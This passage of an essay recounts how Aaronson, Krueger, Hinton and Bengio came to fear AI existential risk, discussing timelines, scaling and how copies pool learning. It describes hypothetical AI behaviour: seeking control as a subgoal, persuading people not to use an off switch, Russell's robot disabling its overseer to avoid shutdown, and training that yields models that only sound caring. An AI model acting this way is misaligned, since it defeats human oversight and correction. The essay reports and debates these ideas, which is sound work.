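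Aaronson had known about the arguments for AI risk since about 2005, and about Yudkowsky's appeals to drop everything else and work on it. He kept his distance from them, and in 2008 he wrote a post called *The Singularity Is Far*. Even if the danger was real, he used to ask, what did anyone want him to do about it today? He thought so little was known about a future superintelligence that anything he tried would probably be useless or make things worse. Julia Wise had much the same difficulty in 2011, though Aaronson was far better placed to do technical work.

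Aaronson's move to AI safety began in the comments on his blog, where several readers asked what it would take to get him to work on AI alignment. He treated this as an amusing hypothetical and replied that it wasn't mostly about money. He would mainly need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had an "absolutely terrible track record" of working on topics because he felt he should. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided that he was serious.

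Without that message he might well have left the idea as a joke. Before any offer, he had also told his readers that an interesting problem would draw him in, which is better evidence of his motives than an explanation written after he had accepted. GPT-3 was two years old by then, so if the model alone had been enough to persuade him, he could have started in 2020.

Aaronson also says that language models played a large part in his turn to AI safety. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had "recalibrated" his understanding of what the world would look like for the rest of his life. He had not predicted that such impressive systems would exist by 2022, and he thought that scientists should update their views when reality clearly surprises them, instead of finding clever reasons to dismiss the surprise. He did not regard the new systems as AGI, but they were powerful enough that worrying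 about AGI now seemed to him more like prudence than science fiction.

The language models also made Aaronson more hopeful, which is unusual among these accounts. By 2022 Yudkowsky, in contrast, thought that humanity was almost certainly doomed and that safety research had basically no promising directions. Aaronson gave part of the credit for his optimism to Paul Christiano, a former student who had moved from quantum computing to AI safety and had laid what Aaronson saw as foundations for a mathematical theory. He gave even more credit to the models themselves, because researchers could at last test their intuitions on real systems. He had long asked what there was to do about AI safety, and finding an answer after GPT-3 changed his view at least as much as becoming convinced that there was something to fear.

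The projects Aaronson was considering were close to his existing work. One was about how a weaker system, or a person, could check what a stronger one does. Complexity theorists study many problems where checking a solution is easy but finding one seems much harder, and they conjecture that for some the gap grows exponentially. Machine learning has a milder version, since it is easier to recognise a picture of a cat than to produce one. Aaronson wondered how far researchers could widen this gap, for instance by having two AI systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge. He also thought about how a system could learn when one wrong move might be fatal, and about what it means to explain a neural network's output. When a commenter suggested that he was too old for AI, he answered that he was "only" 41 and would be doing complexity theory as he always had, applied to a new subject.

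The change was smaller than it sounds. Aaronson was going for a year, would still spend 30% of his time on his quantum computing centre in Texas, and planned to return to it fully afterwards. GPT-3 seems to have made the subject respectable enough for him to consider, the problems made it attractive, and Leike's message turned an idle answer into a decision. It's hard to say how much each mattered, because without any one of them he might well have stayed where he was.

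Replying to critics in an update to the post, Aaronson admitted that he had waited until he could point to GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and other advances to justify the topic to anyone who might criticise him. He believed that he had a principled reason. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so he thought the best time to join a fringe subject was when you could see how it would become mainstream. He had done this with quantum computing as a teenager in the 1990s. He also thought that if he had tried harder to be right early, he might have accepted many dubious worries that would have paralysed him. He admitted that this reasoning could be self-serving.

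Aaronson's rule is about when a researcher can be useful, so it gives no reason to doubt that a danger is real before researchers can help with it. The rule also depends on other people ignoring it, because no fringe subject would become mainstream if every scientist waited until it looked likely to. Christiano had gone into AI safety years earlier and produced some of the work that attracted Aaronson to it.

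### Practical alignment and private alarm

David Krueger, who had feared AI since before 2012, saw attitudes in his own field change in these years. He recalls that alignment research surged from 2020, shortly before he became a professor, and that fear had little to do with it. GPT-3 had abilities that took special skill to elicit, and getting a model to do what it was capable of turned out to be a technical problem with commercial value. For example, the training method of Ouyang and colleagues made GPT-3 much better at following instructions.

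Krueger remembers that at first, students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had the same conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference. Within a few years, nearly everyone in the field accepted that there was an alignment problem, but most said it did not threaten human existence. These researchers changed what they worked on, and perhaps what they thought language models could do, without becoming much more worried. Krueger had mixed feelings about their arrival. He thought the popular methods did little to make AI trustworthy and might make it very useful without making it safe.

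From 2021, and more in 2022, he also noticed that AI professors and other researchers who had been in the field at least as long as he had were approaching him with serious fears of human extinction and asking what they should do. Their questions had changed from what alignment was to whether he had been right all along. Far from everyone did this, and the subject was still somewhat taboo. Some people hinted at their concerns first to see how he would react.

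Krueger doesn't give names or numbers, so his account can't show how common such fears were. He had been open about his own fears for years, so newly frightened colleagues were more likely to go to him than those who had looked at GPT-3 and felt reassured. His new position may also have made him easier for other professors to approach. Still, if he has the dates right, some experienced researchers were alarmed before ChatGPT was released, when the evidence was GPT-3 and its immediate successors.

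Samuel Bowman, who had worked on neural networks for text since his doctorate, led an alignment research group at New York University from 2022 to 2024 and now works on technical safety at Anthropic, according to the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*. He may have moved into safety because he had become afraid of human extinction or because he had found a good research problem, since either motive can lead to the same career.

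## Geoffrey Hinton: a new view of digital intelligence

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began telling interviewers that AI might wipe out humanity. He was 75 and had worked on neural networks for about half a century, so many people took his alarm more seriously than they would have taken an outsider's. Newspapers described a change of heart, and so did he. He had mostly changed his opinion of how well machines learn. He had made one of his main points, about control, as early as 2015.

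### What Hinton said before 2023

Hinton took up neural networks because he wanted to understand the brain. He told GV (2022), Google's venture capital arm, that as a psychology student he had decided psychologists were clueless about how things worked, and had hoped computer models would get further. For decades the models did very little. Joshua Rothman writes in his New Yorker profile of Hinton, republished with Chip Scanlan's annotations in Nieman Storyboard, that Hinton thought the project might succeed in a century, after his death. When Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that it showed neural networks as a promising technology, and it didn't bother him that the computer that destroys the world was one.

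In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian, who was writing a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, asked Hinton whether people could control an advanced AI. Hinton replied that this was like asking if a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of how biology has wired her, but otherwise less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He didn't expect such AI before 2070. He also told Bostrom that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

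These remarks don't fit well with how he tells the story now. Forbes Australia's Shivaune Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, describes a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 at which he said that he and his peers had assumed throughout his career that it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. That may well have been the usual assumption in the field, but his own answer in 2015 was much gloomier. He was 67 then and expected such an AI no earlier than 2070, so he could leave the problem to others.

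Hinton also believed that brains learned better than machines. In September 2017 he told Axios, in an interview reposted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*, that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each weight (connection strength) in a network to reduce its error. Hinton had helped to make backpropagation famous, and nearly all of modern AI depends on it, but he wanted the field to find something else. He was talking about engineering, not danger, but anyone who thinks the main learning method is a dead end will expect human-level AI to need a breakthrough, which can take a long time.

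In his last few years at Google, Hinton wanted to build chips that stored each weight in the physical properties of the hardware, roughly as a brain does, instead of as a number in memory. According to Rothman, Hinton hoped this would cut the power such a system needed from a megawatt to about thirty watts. The drawback was that nobody could copy what one machine had learned into another, so every machine "would have to go to school", and its knowledge would be lost when it failed. Hinton called this mortal computation. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT launched, he was still presenting it to a machine learning conference as the next kind of computer.

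### The departure from Google

Hinton's public forecasts began to change a few months later. In late March 2023, while still working at Google, he told *CBS Mornings* that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. CBS News' *“Godfather of artificial intelligence” leaves Google* later revisited the interview. By the start of May, when the New York Times reported his departure, he tentatively expected AI to outsmart people in 5 to 20 years, having once thought it would take up to 50, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. His estimate had moved from 2070 at the earliest, his answer in 2015, to between 2028 and 2043.

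Hinton told MIT Technology Review in an interview around the same time that he had "suddenly switched" his views. He went on to say, as quoted by Fortune, that the machines were already very close to people in intelligence and would go well beyond them, and he asked how we would survive that. Two days after the news of his departure, he told a conference that he was "sounding the alarm" about a threat to human existence that he now thought was relatively close, MIT Sloan reported.

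Accounts differ on why Hinton resigned. Newser, summarising the Times, wrote that he grew concerned when Google stopped behaving responsibly in its race with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing. Hinton publicly rejected this, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". The Decoder (2023) reports a slightly less favourable version, in which Google had been as responsible as a company can be under capitalism but ultimately answered to its shareholders. Hinton's own statement is better evidence than Newser's second-hand summary. It also implies a problem that is harder to fix, because if competition is the cause, replacing a careless company with a careful one won't remove it.

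He seems to have been frightened for some time before he said so in public. Ben Lazarus met him for the Spectator minutes after the Times published its story (*The godfather of AI*, 2023). Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months, and compared the new systems to aliens who had landed without our quite noticing because they spoke such good English. This was in early May, which would put the start of his alarm in the winter, not long after he was recommending mortal computation.

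Hinton's forecasts and his explanation of them are much better evidence of what had changed in his mind than his resignation is. At 75, he could have had many reasons to leave his job, and he did not take up safety research afterwards. When Rothman asked him what we should do, he said he didn't know, and he envied climate scientists, who at least know what a solution would look like.

### Jokes, general knowledge and "autocomplete"

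Hinton had been telling people for years that it would be a long time before an AI could explain why a joke was funny. He was surprised that PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, could do it. Google published examples in April 2022, nearly eight months before ChatGPT came out.

He later tried a joke of his own on ChatGPT. Fox News had asked him for an interview, and he considered replying with the single line "Fox News is an oxy moron". According to Rothman, Hinton asked ChatGPT to explain the joke, and it replied that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. The test was fair in one respect, because he had just made the joke up and ChatGPT could not have memorised an explanation. But it needed a hint to explain the space, and a clever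 reading of a pun is not always the one its author intended. The exchange is good evidence of flexibility with language, but weak evidence of any other ability.

Hinton thought the models could do this because a system has to understand what a text is about to predict the next word very well, so training it to predict forces it to understand. He told Rothman that people who dismissed the models as glorified autocomplete hadn't thought through what really good autocomplete would require. The scaling laws give his theory some support, since the error keeps falling as networks grow, and shortcuts that don't require understanding must stop helping at some point. But "forces" is too strong, because training rewards whatever lowers the error, and GPT-3 lowered it a great deal while still failing at most long sums.

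The models also knew a great deal for their size. A human brain has around a hundred trillion connections. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that the big language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. By the autumn, in the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) had raised this to thousands of times. He concluded that backpropagation, which he had distrusted for years, might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does.

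OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so the trillion was a guess. The comparison also counts only knowledge that people write down. A person's connections handle balance, eyesight and voice recognition too, and nobody knows how to convert those abilities into an equivalent number of facts. But Hinton estimated that GPT-4 had a hundredth of the brain's connections and knew hundreds of times as much as a person. Those estimates could be well off and still give someone who had assumed that brains were far ahead a reasonable cause for doubt.

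### How identical copies pool what they learn

The argument that Hinton relies on most is about copying. A digital network is a list of numbers, and two computers that hold the same list will behave in the same way. That allows a form of learning that people cannot match:

1. Engineers load the same weights onto many computers.
2. Each copy reads different text and works out how it would change every weight to reduce its own error.
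3. The computers exchange these proposed changes, average them, and apply the average to every copy.
4. The copies are identical again, and each has gained something from text that it never read.

With K copies, the rule for each weight w is

w(new) = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

where Δ₁ is the change that the first copy proposes, and so on. Suppose that a weight stands at 0.50. A copy reading chemistry would raise it by 0.04 and a copy reading law would lower it by 0.02. The average is a rise of 0.01, and both copies move to 0.51.

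This works because the weight in a given place on the list does the same job in every copy. The connections in two brains don't match up this way. Even if a surgeon could measure every connection in a chemist's brain, the measurements would be useless in a lawyer's, where the neurons are connected differently and respond differently. To pass on what she knows, the chemist has to put it into words, and the lawyer has to adjust his own brain until he can produce similar words. This is why Hinton calls education slow and painful.

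The same property lets knowledge outlast the machine. If a computer fails, another can run its weights. Rothman reports Hinton's more extreme example, in which every digital computer is destroyed but someone has kept a file of the weights. People could then restore the system by building a new computer and loading the file. Mortal computation would have sacrificed this ability to use less electricity. Hinton came to think, with some regret, that digital computation was probably more powerful, though it used more energy.

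How big is the difference in bandwidth? Notes on one of his lectures, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, give about 100 bits for a spoken sentence and trillions of bits for one exchange between copies. Take a network with a trillion weights and store each as a 16-bit number. One copy's proposed changes then come to

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

which is 160 billion times as much as the sentence. Someone who heard one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 25,000 years to take in the same number of bits.

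That figure badly overstates what the copy has learned. If the copy read a million tokens before the exchange, any other copy could reproduce its entire 16-trillion-bit message by reading the same tokens, because all the copies began with the same weights. The message therefore contains no more new information than the text did. If the network gave each correct token a probability of 25%, each token supplied 2 bits of new information, which makes 2 million bits in total, or about one for every 8 million that the computers transmitted. The rest are redundant because they follow from the text and the starting weights. By this rough measure, the exchange is worth at most 20,000 sentences, not 160 billion.

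But Hinton's point still holds after the correction. He likes to imagine 10,000 copies of a model, each reading something different. Together they could share up to 20 billion bits of new information in a single exchange, equivalent to 200 million sentences. A person who heard a sentence every five seconds would need more than 30 years to hear them all. Computers can repeat the exchange many times a day.

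A more serious difficulty is that pooling does not make the network learn more from any given piece of text. When copies exchange changes after every small step, the average is the same as the change that one network would make if it read all the text itself. If the copies train separately for too long, their weights may drift so far apart that the average works worse than any of them, so engineers pool small changes very often. The example in the lecture notes, in which each copy takes a different course and all of them then know every course, is also too simple. If only one copy out of 10,000 changes a weight, plain averaging shrinks that change by a factor of 10,000.

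People lack the time, however. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 1,700 years to read without a break at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. A machine that learned no better than people do, or even somewhat worse, could still acquire far more knowledge.

Neural networks trained with backpropagation do seem to learn worse than the brain, at least from scratch. Children learn their first language from perhaps a hundred million words by their teens, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 needed. This is a natural objection to the claim that backpropagation is better than the brain at learning. Hinton replied in MIT Technology Review that the comparison is between an adult with years of experience and a network with none. A language model that has already been trained learns new tasks very quickly, often from a handful of examples in the prompt. His reply only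 partly answers the objection, because a trained model is a fairer match for an adult but had to read more than any adult ever has to become one.

By 2026 Hinton was again crediting the brain with something machines lacked. At a summit that Workday reported on, he said that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were missing "fast weights", connections that change within moments and store what has just happened. He thought these were how brains manage to compete at all. So the argument from copying is stronger as a claim about speed and storage than as a claim that machines learn more from each thing they read.

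### From a better learner to a danger

A system that learns quickly is dangerous only if it does something harmful with what it knows. To explain why it might, Hinton uses the standard argument about subgoals. He told Rothman that a useful system must be able to set its own subgoals, and that getting more control helps with nearly everything. In an October 2023 *60 Minutes* interview covered by Fortune (2023), he said he didn't expect an off switch to protect people, because the systems would have read every novel and all of Machiavelli and would be very good at talking people out of using it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects the step from intelligence to a wish for control, while Bengio accepts it and also uses the argument about copies.

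None of this was new to Hinton in 2023. Large AI companies had been training networks across many computers for years, and he must have thought about machines whose knowledge outlives them when he designed one whose knowledge dies with it. He had made the point about control to Khatchadourian in 2015, and he repeated it almost unchanged to The Decoder, saying that he knew of no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. But he had lacked a reason to think that digital networks would get so far with the methods they already used. As long as he believed that brains had a much better learning procedure, he didn't find it very frightening that a digital network could be copied 10,000 times.

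PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4 undermined that belief, and the rest of his reasoning then led him to a new view. The models' capabilities shocked Hinton, but he also came away with an explanation that other people could check and that applied to systems nobody had built yet. Joe Carlsmith had nearly the opposite experience in the same months. The new models frightened him, although he had no new argument and thought he should have been worried already.

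Hinton mostly changed his mind about when AI would outsmart people. His earliest date for it became about four decades earlier, while David Krueger's forecast has moved by perhaps two years since 2012. It is harder to tell whether Hinton also came to think such AI more dangerous. He told The Decoder that he had "suddenly become aware" that something really bad could happen. If he meant that the idea was new to him, that is hard to reconcile with his views in 2015. He more likely meant that a remote possibility had become something that might affect his own children.

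Hinton did not come to regret his work. When a journalist asked him about regret, he replied with a link to Edith Piaf singing "Non, je ne regrette rien". He says that when he began, nobody expected the technology to succeed, or to advance so fast once it did.

### Hinton's views by late 2026

Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and repeated the warning in his speech. He said we had no idea whether we could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than ourselves, and called for urgent research into how to stop them from wanting to take over (quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*). He estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will drive people extinct within a few decades.

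Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that this number was not grounded in science and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang is right that the figure doesn't come from a calculation, but neither does any figure close to zero. He could also have cited Hinton's mistaken claim in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. That mistake is a reason to be careful with Hinton's predicted dates, but it has little bearing on whether anyone could control a system smarter than people.

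The bus comparison is imperfect because a passenger can wait for the next bus, and Hinton doesn't think humanity has that choice. In an October 2026 interview, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that AI would not stop, and that it was too valuable to medicine, science and education for people to refuse it. He uses it himself. When he described a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm to GPT, it designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes. The same work would once have taken him a week.

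Hinton wants governments to treat advanced AI like a new drug, requiring companies to show that a system is safe before they sell it. He thought there might be only one or two years left to set this up, especially if AI began to speed up its own development. He had heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators and agreed with it. The briefing left him slightly more hopeful, though he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried. The same month, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack and to keep a record of failures.

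Hinton's attitude to slowing AI development has shifted somewhat. In 2023 he declined to sign a petition for a six-month pause because China would not stop. In November 2026 he told Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that competition with China was a reason to press on. Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow the technology down. He also thought AI that could build its own successors was close.

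Hinton had already voiced some of the other views that made headlines. Robert Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported that Hinton thought we might turn out to have been better off without AI. Hinton had told Rothman three years earlier that this was a perfectly reasonable thing to say, and compared it with wondering whether we should have left fossil fuels in the ground. He also gave Booth a newer, short-term forecast that AI might cause a large incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. People will be able to check this forecast soon, unlike a 10% to 20% chance over decades.

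### AI as a mother

Hinton's most unusual proposal is that developers should give AI something like a mother's care for her baby. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he compared two ways of living with something that will outgrow us. One is like keeping a tiger cub and hoping it stays friendly. The other is to stop thinking of AI as an obedient assistant and build a system that looks after us as a mother looks after a helpless infant.

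The idea goes back to his conversation with Khatchadourian, in which he gave a baby and its mother as the one exception to the rule that the less intelligent do not control the more intelligent. A baby gets its way by crying because evolution has made the mother unable to ignore it. Hinton reasons that if this is the only arrangement known to work, people should copy it.

EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that Hinton questioned whether a protective drive could survive in a system able to rewrite its own code. One hopeful answer is that an AI that cared about people would have a reason to preserve that care, just as most mothers would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children. This only helps if the AI really cares to begin with, and nobody knows how to ensure that. The usual method, training on people's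 ratings, would also reward an AI that had only learned to sound motherly. In Toronto Hinton called this method a temporary band-aid, according to Field, since a system that produces answers people like may still be pursuing something else.

Some critics reject the proposal's premise. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that after Hinton made the case at a summit in New York, cognitive scientists disagreed about whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for prediction. If it is only a tool, it makes no sense to talk about its instincts. But a tool that sets its own subgoals and acts on them for days at a time could still do a lot of damage, so resolving this dispute would not show whether AI is safe.

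Accepting Hinton's proposal would also mean accepting a baby's lack of control. A baby influences its mother, but she decides where they live, what it eats and when it goes to bed. Human babies eventually outgrow this dependence, but people under Hinton's proposal never would, because the AI would keep getting further ahead. So even a perfectly devoted AI mother might permanently deprive humanity of control over its future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

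## Yoshua Bengio: from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years

Yoshua Bengio heard the case for existential risk from one of his students about eight years before he acted on it. Around the start of 2015, when the press was covering Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* heavily, Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger. He posted the broadcast to his laboratory's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter on AI risk from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. David Krueger, a master's student Bengio was helping to supervise, disagreed at length. Krueger recalls in his newsletter, The Real AI, that the thread grew to 66 replies, 21 of them his own and 11 from Bengio.

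Krueger has since published his opening email, in which he complained that the research agenda behind the open letter was not urgent enough. He quoted its warning that an AI might resist being switched off, a problem nobody had yet solved. He thought political change mattered even more than research, because many countries and companies would care more about the immediate benefits of powerful AI than about the long-term risk.

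We know of Bengio's replies through Krueger, who thought they were weak. He remembers Bengio saying that people were worried because they "read too much science fiction", and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. The whale comparison is a poor answer to Bostrom, whose argument didn't depend on brain size. But it is related to a view that Bengio held for years and defended much better, that making a neural network bigger would not be enough.

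His published remarks from the time were sceptical too, but less dismissive. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) put him among the experts who thought the alarm premature, but noted that he didn't rule out danger in the distant future. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him about machines that improve themselves until nobody can control them. Bengio replied that AI didn't work like that. He said machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and were "so stupid" that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. He agreed that people should discuss the eventual consequences, but was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

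In the LessWrong post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, V_V (2016) took the interview as a sign that Bengio had joined the public sceptics. Krueger, by then a doctoral student in the same laboratory, replied in the comments that he had talked to Bengio several times and that he "has moved on this issue". Krueger wrote this years before ChatGPT, so his account was not shaped by hindsight about it. Bengio had started to change his mind by 2016, although he still thought the danger was remote.

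### Reading Stuart Russell in 2019

In 2019 Bengio read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about misalignment and the loss of control over AI. He later wrote that he had understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. At the time, he still thought AI research was on a good course, with some adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and was content to continue his own work.

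A public argument on Facebook that autumn shows how much he had absorbed. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an article against fears of an AI takeover, and Russell replied with a mathematical version of his coffee-fetching robot example. In it, the robot's only reward is 1 for delivering the cup, and there is a probability p that a person will switch it off first. The robot can also press a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it will press the button however small p is.

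In the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio asked LeCun what he made of this. LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards. Bengio wrote that it was not clear that people could solve misalignment, but that it seemed reasonable to think they would in the future. He suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. When LeCun suggested that a second AI could set the first one's objectives, Bengio replied that such learned judges tend to be biased and that many unknowns were left to research.

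He also raised his own worry that, even if a technical solution existed, nobody could guarantee that no single person would unleash a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed for power. In late 2023 he said he had realised this only recently, after his timeline changed, but the Facebook debate shows that he had thought of it at least three years before ChatGPT. Even an honest account of a change of mind can date ideas too late, though he probably meant that the worry had only recently come to seem pressing.

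By the end of 2019, Bengio had accepted most of the argument. He thought misalignment was a real and unsolved problem, and he saw that some people might not use a solution even if one were found, but he thought such machines were "not for tomorrow".

### Why he thought bigger networks would not be enough

Bengio had a technical reason for thinking so. In a talk in Montreal in October 2019, covered in Synced's *Yoshua Bengio on Human vs Machine Intelligence* (2019), he used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, like recognising a face, while System 2 is slow, conscious and logical, like working through a long sum. Bengio said deep learning was very good at System 1 but needed to get better at System 2.

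Bengio told the audience that he didn't think progress would come just from larger datasets, bigger models and faster chips, which some people expected to be enough, because many pieces were still missing. Machines needed far more examples than people to learn a new task, coped badly with situations unlike those in their training data, and had a poor grasp of cause and effect. He had spent years trying to supply some of these missing pieces, and had argued in his papers that neural networks would need them.

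Within a year, GPT-3 cast doubt on part of this view. Learning faster from fewer examples was at the top of Bengio's list, and in May 2020 GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a handful of examples in the prompt. He later called that ability a "regime change". His accounts of his own change of mind begin with ChatGPT, though he was unusually well placed to notice what GPT-3 could do. TIME credits him with laying the foundations of large language models in 2003, when he showed that a neural network could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word.

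In Bengio's defense, GPT-3 had needed far more text than any person could read to become such a quick learner, so it was hardly efficient overall. But in the 2016 interview, he had told Knight that a machine would understand a paragraph when people could ask it any question about the text and get a reasonable answer, as they would from a person. GPT-3 passed this test some of the time, and ChatGPT passed it often enough that millions of people could see it.

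### The winter of 2022 to 2023

Bengio wrote his fullest account in August 2023. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found that its answers were incoherent in unusual cases, which suggested to him that it was still a long way from System 2. Within a month or two, though, he grew increasingly impressed by how well it worked the rest of the time. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected at all. It made things up and contradicted itself, but in most cases it at least appeared to reason. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he thought its progress on System 2 was obvious.

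His publications from this period reflect this gradual change. He wrote that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" in *Yoshua Bengio wants neural nets that reason*, a short essay for the education company DeepLearning.AI. The essay probably dates from the last days of December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 Bengio and Hu began *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* by saying that scaling seemed to work really well, then argued that the resulting systems still did not think as people do. On 29 March Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, as recorded in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, published soon afterwards, he wrote that he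 probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

His later accounts are more dramatic. TIME reported in September 2023 that his reaction to ChatGPT had been "visceral", though it added that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026) describes a decision, made when ChatGPT came out, to devote his life to reducing the risks. The August 2023 account deserves more trust because it is the earliest full one and matches what he was publishing that winter. It also says that he began by trying to show that ChatGPT didn't work, a detail that someone inventing a conversion story would probably leave out.

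Bengio thought it likely that OpenAI had kept the same basic design for GPT-4 and added computing power, training time and data, although OpenAI has not published enough to settle this. The apparent lack of a new idea was important to him because it affected how soon he could expect further progress. If GPT-4 had relied on some new mechanism for reasoning, he could have counted it as one of the breakthroughs he was waiting for and assumed that the next might be decades away. Instead, scaling seemed to have provided part of the ability he had said it would not, and a company with enough money can buy more chips without waiting for a breakthrough.

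In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a set of questions and answers from June 2023, Bengio still agreed that AI lacked fundamental pieces that scaling might not supply, but he found this less reassuring than he had when networks seemed hopelessly far from human abilities. Networks were now much closer, and billions of dollars were going into the field. He had also spent more than two years working on a new way to train large networks that might fill the gap in reasoning, and other groups were working on the same problem.

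In the same months, Geoffrey Hinton came to suspect that the standard learning method was already better than the brain's, while Bengio thought that it still lacked something and might soon get it. Bengio did borrow Hinton's argument that identical copies can pool what they learn, as a reason to expect that AI would surpass us as soon as it reached human level. TIME quotes Bengio as saying that they had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". That makes it less likely that one simply persuaded the other, but they were old colleagues reacting to the same two products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be.

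The FAQ also contains a good objection, that progress on reasoning might only reveal the next obstacle, as often happens in research. Bengio called this "very true" and replied that nobody could know whether another obstacle remained, and that with so much at stake it was wiser to be prudent. This is a sound reason for taking precautions, but it doesn't help to estimate a date.

### 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence

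In August 2023, Bengio wrote that he had previously expected human-level AI in decades to centuries, but now expected it in 5 to 20 years (between 2028 and 2043) with 90% confidence.

His figures varied a little between occasions. The June FAQ also gave a range of 5 to 20 years, but for superhuman intelligence and with 95% confidence. It gave his old estimate as "20 to 100 years". *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), submitted to the US Senate, gave it as "decades or even centuries". He told The New Yorker Radio Hour that he and most of his colleagues had expected something like ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years and human-level AI in perhaps 50. These differences matter little, because even the shortest of the old estimates put the danger near or beyond the end of his career.

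The top of the new range is harder to defend than the bottom. If he divided the remaining 10% evenly, he thought there was only a 5% chance that human-level AI would take more than 20 years. The median estimate in a large survey of machine learning researchers that year was a 50% chance by 2047. Bengio also wrote in the FAQ that, with luck, superhuman AI might take many more decades, which should be very surprising to someone 95% sure of human-level AI within 20 years. He may have meant the range more loosely than the percentage suggests. His case for acting depends on the bottom of the range anyway, because people need to prepare if human-level AI could plausibly arrive within five years, even if it could also take fifty.

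### "One plus one equals two"

In the autumn of 2023 Bengio explained his change of mind to the journalist Garrison Lovely in an Obsolete interview, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He said Russell's book had taught him that making AI safe was not easy. So when his timeline changed, "one plus one equals two": AI might come in five years, and nobody knew how to make it safe.

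The danger depends on whether superhuman AI arrives before researchers learn to control it. Suppose they need 30 years. If such an AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 100 years from now, the chance that it arrives before they are ready is one in eight. If it arrives between 5 and 20 years from now, it is certain to arrive before they are ready. Even if they need only 10 years, the shorter timeline raises the chance from zero to one in three. These numbers are made up, and a uniform spread is a crude assumption, but they show how a shorter timeline could transform Bengio's judgment of the danger even though his opinion of the safety problem had barely changed since 2019.

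He added that politics might be slower than research. Even a perfect recipe for safe AI would not help if people ignored it because it was slower or more expensive, and laws and treaties take years. Someone could also create a dangerous AI deliberately, since a small minority of people want to build machines that are smarter than humans and have their own interests and drive for self-preservation. Bengio thought building such machines should be a crime, like cloning humans.

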